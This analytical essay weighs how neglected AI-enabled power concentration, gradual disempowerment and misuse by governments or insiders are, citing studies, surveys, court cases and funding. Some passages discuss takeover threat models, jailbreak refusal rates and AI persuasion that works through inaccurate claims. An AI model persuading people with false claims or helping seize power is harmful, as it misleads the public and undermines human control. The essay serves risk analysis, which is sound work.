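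The comparison omits that power passed from aristocrats to other people, including most readers' ancestors. Someone who thinks that AI systems can have lives worth caring about may accept a similar transfer to machines, but others will not. When a commenter suggested that people could widen their moral concern to include AI, Duvenaud called this surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and doubted that the new rulers would extend the same concern to humans. Davidson's point is harder to dismiss because it concerns only AI that really does serve people. The two sides disagree partly about whether people could tell if AI was serving them, and take back control if they were wrong.

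### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026) raises another objection, from sociology, in *Why do we need social singularity?* He criticises Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who described how many smaller harms from AI could add up to a collapse. He says that both accounts treat technology as the driving force and society as passive. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and their societies slide towards disaster with no serious opposition.

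Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, not only to what is happening. If customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Fear of AI could similarly produce protests, new parties or bans long before AI systems could replace everyone. He uses the term "social singularity" for such a break in social life caused by the expectation of very powerful AI. He follows the historian Alex Roland in comparing technology to an open door that people may choose not to walk through.

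The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposing forces, including boycotts, strikes, regulation and revolution, and they devote a section to the objection that institutions could restrain each other. They argue that these forces will weaken or backfire, but they never estimate how strong the opposition might be. For example, they explain why a strike would hurt less in an automated economy, but not whether workers would strike earlier, while it still hurt a great deal.

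The outcome could depend on timing, because resistance is most effective while employers and armies still need people. If wages rise during that period, as in the curve that Kulveit and colleagues borrow, workers may see little reason to resist. Jedlička's point about belief is a good answer to this, because people can act on what they expect as well as on their current pay. But not all of his mechanisms would help ordinary people, since a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police sooner. Jedlička's argument widens the range of possible futures, as he intends, but it gives no reason to think that a better outcome is the most likely.

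### Governments that chase the latest crisis

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is much more pessimistic. Sahoo claims that once AGI exists, people would lose influence mainly through policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden dangers.

In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to hold attention make dramatic events look more urgent than slow ones. Governments keep moving money and experts to the latest emergency. For example, an economist who could have foreseen a financial collapse leaves because crises keep interrupting her work. Human judgement then looks slow and expensive, so officials hand over more decisions to AI and lose the skill to question them. Finally, the systems keep applying the values their designers wrote into them after people have changed their minds.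 In his simulations, governments reach a point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as a right to contest AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it.

These numbers deserve little weight. No government runs on AGI, so there is nothing to check the model against, and its results follow from the equations and values that Sahoo chose. A model in which lost skills hardly ever return will produce a point of no return. The claim that myopia is the main mechanism is also unsupported, because showing that myopia could disempower people does not show that it matters more than competition between companies or the loss of tax revenue. Mass unemployment would also be very visible, so a government preoccupied with headlines would have to respond to it.

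Sahoo's account is more useful as an explanation of how officials might fail to notice what is happening, the step Davidson finds hardest to believe. It describes advisers who are accurate about each emergency and a government with nobody left to ask about the long run. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention that emergencies can't draw on, and a rule that people must deliberate over some decisions themselves, even if that takes longer. If such measures can work, the decline is not inevitable. But a government would have to adopt them while it still had officials who could plan ahead, and he does not explain why a government already caught in the cycle would do so.

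## Is misuse still neglected?

Whether misuse is still neglected depends on who is doing it. Since 2023, the largest AI developers have adopted policies that commit them to test new models for dangerous biological and cyber skills, and to add safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. These policies mostly concern outsiders, such as a criminal with a subscription, and offer much less protection against those who have permission to use a system, such as a government with a contract or the head of the company that built it.

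### When a model becomes good enough at hacking

Critical is the top grade on OpenAI's scale for its models' cyber skills. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to meet this definition. Astra had a perfect score on an existing test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown ones.

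OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time, though real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also uses separate programs to look for signs of abuse, applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, and is at first limiting the most advanced cyber skills to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt honest users' work unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

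It is hard to call a risk neglected when it delays a leading company's main product. There is still good reason to want an independent check, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also treats attacks by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two ways the same damage could happen, so researchers who care mainly about misalignment have a reason to study dangerous cyber skills too.

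### Novices in a biology laboratory

In May 2026, Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 4.8 under its scaling policy for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment, and also ran cyber tests. In June, it concluded that another model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks some biology and cyber tasks, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

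A model can answer hard biology questions and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

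The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

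This is weak evidence that AI is harmless in a laboratory. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Developers have also released much stronger models since then. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain materials.

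The trial shows why laboratory experiments are worth running. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Someone who saw only that result might have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory than the trial found. AI companies helped fund the laboratory trial, a test of their own products' dangers, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

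### AI that wins arguments

Persuasion is harder to police because the people who might misuse it include ordinary customers. A political party that uses AI to win votes, or a company that uses it to sell a policy to the public, may not be breaking any law.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI has become in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

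| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points, relative to the comparison group) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

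AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were very poor at noticing which persuaders made things up. If listeners can't filter out falsehoods, the accuracy of AI persuasion depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the system.

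In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the comparison group, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7. But when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the canvassers and debaters no longer had a detectable effect. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

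These results don't show that AI can swing an election. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes, and most voters would not give a campaign that much attention. A small lasting effect could still matter if people talk to AI every day, but the study did not test that.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich companies, campaigns and states might use the best systems more than anyone else. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems might gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Anthropic's list for Opus 4.8 includes neither way of concentrating influence, though both involve a capability that researchers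 can measure quite precisely.

### When the customer is a government

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows what can happen when a developer restricts an authorised user. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the department replied that it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excludes the company's products from defence contracts.

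Anthropic sued, and courts have reached different conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that, under the law, a contractor does not become a supply chain risk by openly enforcing its restrictions.

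The appeals court did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant any harm. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judges also considered Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

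None of this shows that the department planned mass surveillance. It asked for lawful uses, and it would presumably deny that a lawful use can be misuse. Shah and colleagues use a narrow definition, in which misuse must go against the developer's intent. Oddly, under this definition, watching millions of citizens would be misuse if the government did it with Claude, but not if it used a system whose developer allowed it, even though the citizens would be equally exposed.

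The department also has a point about who should decide, because a company that can veto a military operation has power that no voter gave it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defends Anthropic's right to refuse, but its *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argues that Congress should protect privacy by law instead of leaving people to rely on "the whims of private companies". A statute would bind every supplier, whereas a government can avoid one company's terms by buying from another.

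### What makes misuse researchable

Research on biological and cyber attacks had three advantages: almost everyone agrees that such attacks are harmful, researchers can measure whether a model would help someone carry them out, and the developer can respond by refusing requests or restricting access. Misuse by authorised people already has some of these features.

| Form of misuse | Do people agree that it is harmful? | Can researchers measure it? | Who could prevent it? |
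|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or cyber attack by an outsider | Yes | Yes, though laboratory trials are slow | The developer |
| Political persuasion by a campaign or AI company | Only in some cases | Yes, at least in text conversations | The developer, unless it is the one persuading |
| Surveillance by a government | They disagree about where to draw the line | Partly | Lawmakers and courts, or a developer whose terms the government accepts |

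Surveillance could become easier to study if a legislature defined which kinds are illegal. Researchers could then give a model illegal orders, such as to compile files on a minister's critics, and count how often it obeyed. In June 2026, Anthropic described roughly similar "tracking and surveillance" tests, updated for its model Sonnet 5, that run over several turns of conversation. But a good result for a commercial product reveals little about how a version that a government has negotiated for its own use would behave.

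Capability tests would help less with this kind of misuse than with weapons. A model that can search a million tax records for fraud can also search them for political opponents, and no one would want to remove that skill. The tester has to check who gave the order and whether the law allowed it. This probably requires an inspector with legal access to the government's systems, because the government may not let the developer see how it uses them. Misuse by the head of an AI company is even harder to guard against, since the person responsible for the safeguards could also switch them off.

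Publishing research can also be risky. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the persuasion study, does not allow most of the conversations to be shared, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Biologists manage a similar problem, so the risk makes research harder but doesn't rule it out.

Safeguards against outsiders can also make misuse by insiders more dangerous. Limiting Astra's advanced cyber skills to a few testers keeps criminals from using those skills, but it also gives the testers the kind of exclusive access that worries Forethought. OpenAI plans to widen access for people who defend computer systems, which would reduce this problem if the defenders were chosen fairly.

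The difference in attention fits the critics' idea of a technical tractability filter, because developers have done most about the harms they can test for and block. Incentives could explain it equally well. A company loses little by refusing to help a terrorist, while Anthropic lost defence work after refusing part of what its own government wanted. Researchers can measure persuasion at least as easily as laboratory skills, yet it was missing from Anthropic's list. That suggests being measurable was not enough to get a harm onto the list, though one company's list is weak evidence. Anthropic may simply have judged that a shift in opinion does less harm than an epidemic.

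## How much attention have these risks gained since 2023?

Power concentration has quickly become a higher priority in AI safety since 2023. It now ranks near misalignment on 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems, and a panel of experts placed it among the most serious AI risks. Gradual disempowerment now has a name and a research literature, but it ranks lower. Staffing and funding have lagged behind these rankings, at least for work labelled AI safety.

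### From an appendix to a research agenda

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika described value lock-in and enfeeblement in an appendix to their guide for machine learning researchers. In June 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues published an overview of catastrophic AI risks with a section devoted to the concentration of power.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, argued for more work on structural risks in general. It cited *The Coal Question*, in which the economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal. Because he expected a shortage, Jevons did not ask what would happen if the country kept burning fuel, and he missed the chance to foresee climate change or aggressive oil states. The post warned that AI safety may be making the same mistake by focusing on misalignment and misuse, which are among the first dangers anyone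 would think of. It called for researchers to track the AI capabilities most likely to cause upheaval and project their effects, much as climate scientists do with emissions.

One weakness of the comparison is that Britain could have survived a coal shortage, whereas if misaligned AI took over, people might never get the chance to deal with later problems. If so, it makes sense to concentrate on misalignment first. The writer also said they were wary of drawing strong conclusions from old predictions that failed.

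In 2024, Lukas Finnveden, who later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, published a list of projects other than alignment. More arguments followed in 2025. In January, Kulveit and colleagues published a paper on gradual disempowerment that asked researchers to measure how much influence people still have. In April, Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which proposed audits for secret loyalties, among other measures. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse called for work on problems beyond alignment. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, examined how governments that depend on money from AI companies could lose their economic reasons to serve voters.

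These works call for very different kinds of expertise. An engineer can audit a model for hidden loyalties, while measuring human influence over a government requires political scientists. A claim that interest in AI and power has grown could refer to either kind of work.

Another forum post proposed that effective altruists treat AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy and gradual disempowerment as separate causes alongside AI safety. The writer offered the list only as an illustration, but if people adopted it, a count of AI safety researchers would miss everyone working on these risks.

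### What 80,000 Hours changed

Risks from AI had topped 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems since 2016, but its profile of them was mainly about AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In June 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) notes that the list had already included a related emerging challenge, "risks of stable totalitarianism". The new profile concentrated on the scenarios that seemed most severe and urgent. It also covered cases in which a small group gains dangerous control without setting up what people would traditionally call totalitarianism.

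80,000 Hours was unsure how likely or severe power grabs would be, but thought working on them might still be more important than working on AI takeover, especially because so few people worked on power grabs. Neglect therefore helped raise the ranking, as it should when a funder weighs all three factors instead of filtering by one. 80,000 Hours said it might later lower the ranking if the problem looked less pressing once more people had studied it, or if it added little danger when people dealt properly with the other problems on the list.

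By June 2026, the 80,000 Hours website menu listed extreme power concentration second among its core problems, after power-seeking AI systems and before engineered pandemics. Gradual disempowerment was among the "emerging priorities", a group the organisation had described a year earlier as more speculative. Catastrophic AI misuse was in the same group, although AI companies work hard to prevent biological and cyber attacks. Engineered pandemics, the most feared form of misuse, were listed separately as a core problem.

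80,000 Hours gives power concentration its highest priority rating but says that, for now, most people should bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. It knows of few jobs in the area and few interventions that it would confidently recommend to large numbers of people. It also fears that clumsy work could backfire. Publicity about how a small group could seize a country might inspire ambitious people to try it, or lead factions to try to seize power before their rivals do. For similar reasons, its profile of the problem suggests that "power concentration" is a less provocative name than "power grabs".

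A reader of the profile could therefore agree that the danger is enormous and still reasonably carry on with another job. But the organisation thinks working on the problem is probably the best option for people who are well placed to help.

The rating is also less independent of the campaign than it may look. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, co-authored *AI-Enabled Coups*, and Forethought runs the form for readers who want to work on the problem. Hadshar probably knows who is active in this small field as well as anyone does, but these ties mean that Forethought's and 80,000 Hours' assessments of the risk as important are not independent of each other.

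### Counting people

The same profile estimates that "a few dozen people" are working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, spread over a handful of organisations, and that even fewer do this work full time. It names six organisations that have researched the subject or taken an interest in it: Forethought, Redwood Research, the Institute for Law & AI, Apollo Research, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. Several of these mainly do other things, so adding up their staff would exaggerate the effort.

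There is no similar headcount for gradual disempowerment. The 80,000 Hours profile on that subject only suggests places where relevant research might be possible. These are Forethought, Coefficient Giving, Rethink Priorities and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the work of Kulveit and colleagues. Forethought is the only organisation on both lists.

The whole field of AI safety is much larger. One forum estimate put it at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 in technical work and 500 in other work, such as policy. If "a few dozen" means 40, fewer than 4% of people in AI safety were working on power concentration. The true share of effort was probably lower, because many of those 40 worked on it only part of the time. Some of them may be lawyers or economists whom the larger estimate left out.

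The same writer had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. On these figures, the number of technical workers doubled in three years while the number of non-technical workers grew fivefold, from a quarter of the field to 45 per cent. Some of the growth may come from better counting, but a field that rejected every problem without a technical fix would be unlikely to have grown in this way. If the critics are right that the field was filtering out such problems in 2025, this must have happened within non-technical work too, for instance by steering policy staff towards rules for testing models and away from the question of who controls them. The estimates do not divide policy work by subject, so they cannot show whether this happened.

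Publication counts have a similar gap. A tracker that uses an AI classifier to sort papers accepted at scientific conferences found 2,328 about safety. The number per year grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, and safety's share of all accepted papers grew more than 25-fold. This is good evidence that AI safety has become a normal subject for computer scientists, but poor evidence about power concentration, because researchers who study emergency powers or antitrust law would usually publish in law journals. *Gradual Disempowerment* is an exception, though it appeared as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than experiments.

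The headcount may also have changed since 2025. When Hadshar announced the profile, a grantmaker from Coefficient Giving replied that the risk seemed at least as great as AI takeover, and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027. The grantmaker expected the first 50 people to have a rough time, because they would have to define the problem before they could solve it, and invited anyone with a plan to apply for money to change careers. So at least one large funder did not regard the subject as hopeless, though the reply doesn't show how many people applied.

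### Where the money went

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, from the Future of Life Institute, almost certainly describes the same programme, since the amount and the subject both match. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, offered up to $4 million and reviewed proposals in July and October 2024.

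Funding for the subject came before its best-known arguments, because the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals closed before *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared. The institute already warned of concentrated power, in governments that use AI for surveillance and companies more powerful than elected governments, and of a future in which no human is in charge.

The programme funded 13 projects. If it spent the full $4 million, the average grant was about $308,000, within the expected range of $100,000 to $500,000. One of its aims was to find out who was working on the problem and how.

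| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Articles on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military |
| CalMatters and The Markup | Investigations and data on AI companies' lobbying and campaign donations |
| Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI | Guidance on when national security should affect antitrust cases about AI |
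| Formation Research | A model to forecast how likely it is that a power structure becomes permanent |
| Mila | Simulated societies for testing defences against manipulation by AI |
| OpenMined | A system that lets publishers control their data and charge AI companies for each use |
| Center for AI Safety | A further call for research on safeguards that users cannot easily strip from open models |

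Other grants paid for an index of how AI helps to concentrate power under different types of government, and for a review of laws on mass surveillance. At least five of the 13 projects are journalism, law or political research, and at least three are mainly technical. The funder clearly did not insist on an engineering solution, though it thought technical work could help against concentrated power.

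The portfolio also covers a wide range of work, from reporting on campaign donations to protecting models from tampering, and the people doing it might never read each other's work. Some of these projects would do little against the dangers that worry Forethought. Paying publishers for their data, for example, would not stop a president from using military robots to seize power.

Four million dollars is a small sum for a risk that 80,000 Hours ranks above engineered pandemics, and the programme's rules also kept it narrow. The institute said that proposals would probably not be compelling if they simply strengthened existing ways of limiting power without addressing what is new about AI. An antitrust group seeking money for another lawyer on its ordinary cases would have had a weak application, even if those cases made it harder for an AI company to dominate its market.

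Groups like that can look for money elsewhere. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the Center for Democracy and Technology to defend civil liberties through lobbying and legal work, and the same amount for the Distributed AI Research Institute to help communities gain a say over AI. The round was worth more than four times the Future of Life Institute's programme, but it also covered matters such as labour and the climate, so only part of it counts as work on power.

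### What 272 experts feared

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured concern rather than effort in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In their Delphi study, experts answered anonymously over three rounds between September and November 2025, and could change their answers after seeing other people's ratings and reasons. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, mostly in universities and other research organisations, and 214 of them completed every round.

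The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that the world carries on as it is, then assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

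| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10% or less |
| Misalignment | Not in the top five | About 17% | 9% |

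Power centralisation came fourth, but only 0.02 points behind the top three, a gap far too small to matter. The uncertainty range for its chance of catastrophe is about 12 to 25 per cent. It scored higher on average severity than misalignment, which AI safety researchers have studied for much longer. This comparison is complicated by the panel's separate treatment of "dangerous capabilities", a risk whose definition includes harm by misaligned systems.

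The severity scores also come from different groups of people, since each expert rated only the risks they were familiar with. This problem doesn't affect another question, in which the whole panel chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, and power centralisation second with 23.5 per cent. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent.

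But these experts are not a random sample. Some put themselves forward, and only a fifth of the 826 people the researchers invited through channels they could track took part. People who agree to fill in a long survey about AI risks may well worry about them more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also point out that experts on a subject often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

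The panel defined power centralisation much more broadly than a coup, including power and resources gathering in the hands of whoever owns or can use powerful AI, the unfair sharing of benefits, and growing inequality. Losses of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of world output, were enough to count as a catastrophe, so an expert could forecast one of this kind while expecting every elected government to survive. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

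Eighty members of the panel claimed expertise on power centralisation, more than the few dozen people 80,000 Hours could find worldwide. The breadth of the definition may explain the difference. An economist who studies how AI affects inequality would count in the larger group but probably not in the smaller one. Neither number is wrong, but anyone who quotes either should say who was counted.

The list did not include gradual disempowerment by name. The nearest risk was "loss of human agency", in which people hand important decisions to AI and end up feeling powerless or losing their skills. It was not among the five most severe risks or the five that the panel chose most often as top concerns. This fits the lower place of gradual disempowerment at 80,000 Hours, but the two risks correspond only loosely. The argument about gradual disempowerment is that institutions would stop needing people,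 even people who still made every decision themselves. The five-year horizon is also a poor fit for gradual disempowerment, which could do most of its damage after 2030.

### What experts think can be done

A better test of the tractability filter would be a survey that asks both how severe each risk is and how easily people could reduce it. If researchers avoided problems that they rated as severe but hard to reduce, the critics would have a stronger case. Saeri and colleagues name the lack of a question about tractability as a limitation of their study, and they suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and feasible different remedies would be. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 scores covered both importance and tractability, but they did not cover power held by people.

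In the two scenarios, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation at 18 per cent without precautions and 11 per cent with them, a fall of about 39 per cent. The chance fell by roughly 43 or 44 per cent for weapons and for dangerous capabilities, 47 per cent for misalignment and 58 per cent for AI races. This suggests that the experts thought power centralisation somewhat harder to reduce than the other risks, but still expected precautions to help considerably.

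This evidence is weak because each expert could imagine different precautions. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their design cannot separate a belief that a risk is tractable from the effect of some risks starting higher and having more room to fall. Comparing percentage cuts partly corrects for the different starting levels, but not for the vagueness of the precautions. Still, the differences are far smaller than the gap of twenty times or more needed to justify ignoring a neglected problem in the earlier hypothetical example.

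In a comment, one expert called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are also well placed to collect its benefits, and thought that technical measures alone would struggle to reverse this. Saeri and colleagues agree that safeguards inside a model cannot solve such problems, which they regard as a matter for competition policy, labour protections and governance. These views support the critics' claim that the risks are hard to address by technical means. The critics also claim that researchers stayed away for that reason, but supporting this would take evidence about how researchers chose what to work on.

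### Who else works on power

Much of the relevant work has never been labelled AI safety. 80,000 Hours says that many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society already try to prevent concentrations of power, but that its count includes only those who focus on extreme concentration driven by AI. The count therefore excludes the political scientists whose research on coups Forethought relies on.

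How much it matters that few people work on these risks depends on whether ordinary safeguards still work once AI is involved. A competition lawyer who blocks a merger between two AI companies reduces the danger even if nobody counts her as working on AI risk. But an election monitor cannot tell whether a company secretly controls the army's software. So although the low count fairly reflects how few people study what is new about the threat, it is a poor guide to the obstacles that someone trying to seize power would face.

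The low count is also not enough to determine why only a few dozen people worked on the problem. Researchers may have dismissed it as intractable, but the number could also be low because the subject's main texts were only months old, there were few jobs, and its leading advocate told most people not to enter the field.

A similar pattern can arise for other reasons. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches and official statements by African governments from 2023 to 2026, along with national AI strategies. Every government presented AI as a way to develop the economy. The risks they discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They paid little attention to power concentration and the erosion of democracy, though Kenya's strategy did treat the power of technology platforms as a governance problem.

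Iluobe and Selvan think tractability is part of the reason. A parliament can pass a law against deepfakes, but it cannot control the world's leading AI developers on its own. They also mention that deepfakes embarrass politicians personally, that electricity, schools and hospitals are more urgent needs, and that technology companies influence what governments discuss. They read the documents by hand and judged words instead of actions, so their study cannot show which reason mattered most.

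It does show that the neglect went beyond problems without a technical fix. These governments gave little attention to the dangers of highly advanced AI in general, which by Iluobe and Selvan's definition include misalignment, the risk engineers have worked on most. If the governments had favoured problems with technical solutions, they would have given misalignment more attention than power concentration, but they largely overlooked both.

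## Are these risks too diffuse to act on?

People who call a risk too diffuse to act on may mean that nobody can explain how the harm would happen, that nobody is responsible for it, that nobody could tell whether a remedy had worked, or that the forces behind it are too strong to change. More research might help explain the harm or measure whether a remedy works, but it would not weaken those forces. Power grabs and gradual disempowerment also differ on each of these points, so the objection could apply to one but not the other.

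### How would it happen?

80,000 Hours describes several kinds of power grab step by step, and people could intervene at each step. To take over a state's weapons by hacking, for instance, plotters would have to break into many military AI systems at once. An army could make this harder by buying from several suppliers, so that one flaw did not expose every system. Other routes are less clear. A group with vastly superior AI might persuade others to hand over power or quickly build a secret army, an idea that 80,000 Hours calls "even more sci-fi".

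Accounts of gradual disempowerment differ about the sequence of events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a model in which capable AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy, until they cannot afford what they need to survive. But it also describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". Taxing AI profits to support people might help in the first case, while emergency planning would matter more in the second.

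Jedlička discusses Krook's version, in which people delegate decisions to AI until they pass a tipping point and lose control of society, without ever challenging the machines. Jedlička doubts that any single sequence will prove right, because countries with different political systems will adopt AI at different speeds and some trends may reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one path from delegation to disempowerment, but says that dependence on AI need not lead there and that other paths may look different.

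Davidson complained that the original paper was not concrete enough about how leaders could lose power. Another critic asked for a simple caricature in which every step seemed plausible and AI systems, rather than shareholders or dictators, ended up in control. A defender of the idea answered in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a chess player can predict that a master will beat him, but not how. That is a reason to worry, but it isn't enough for the player to choose a defence. He could still refuse to play, which is roughly what people who want to pause AI recommend.

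Most versions of these risks begin with machines taking over human work and decisions, so people could try to limit or compensate for that step without agreeing on what would follow.

### Who is responsible?

Specific people carry out every power grab, and other people could usually stop them. If a president wants military robots to obey him alone, an official has to approve the contract and a company has to train the robots. But the people best placed to attempt a power grab are among those with the authority to prevent one, and 80,000 Hours warns that they could remove safeguards that became inconvenient. This is a good reason to make sure that no one person can switch off a safeguard, though it does not make the problem diffuse.

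Gradual disempowerment fits this complaint better than power concentration does. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no control system that anyone designed. It can lose control as many local decisions to delegate, often rational ones, accumulate. A hospital might save money by letting an AI system allocate its beds, and a ministry might do the same by letting another draft its budget. If enough such decisions left people no longer running the country, nobody would have chosen that outcome, and nobody would have the authority to reverse all the decisions at once.

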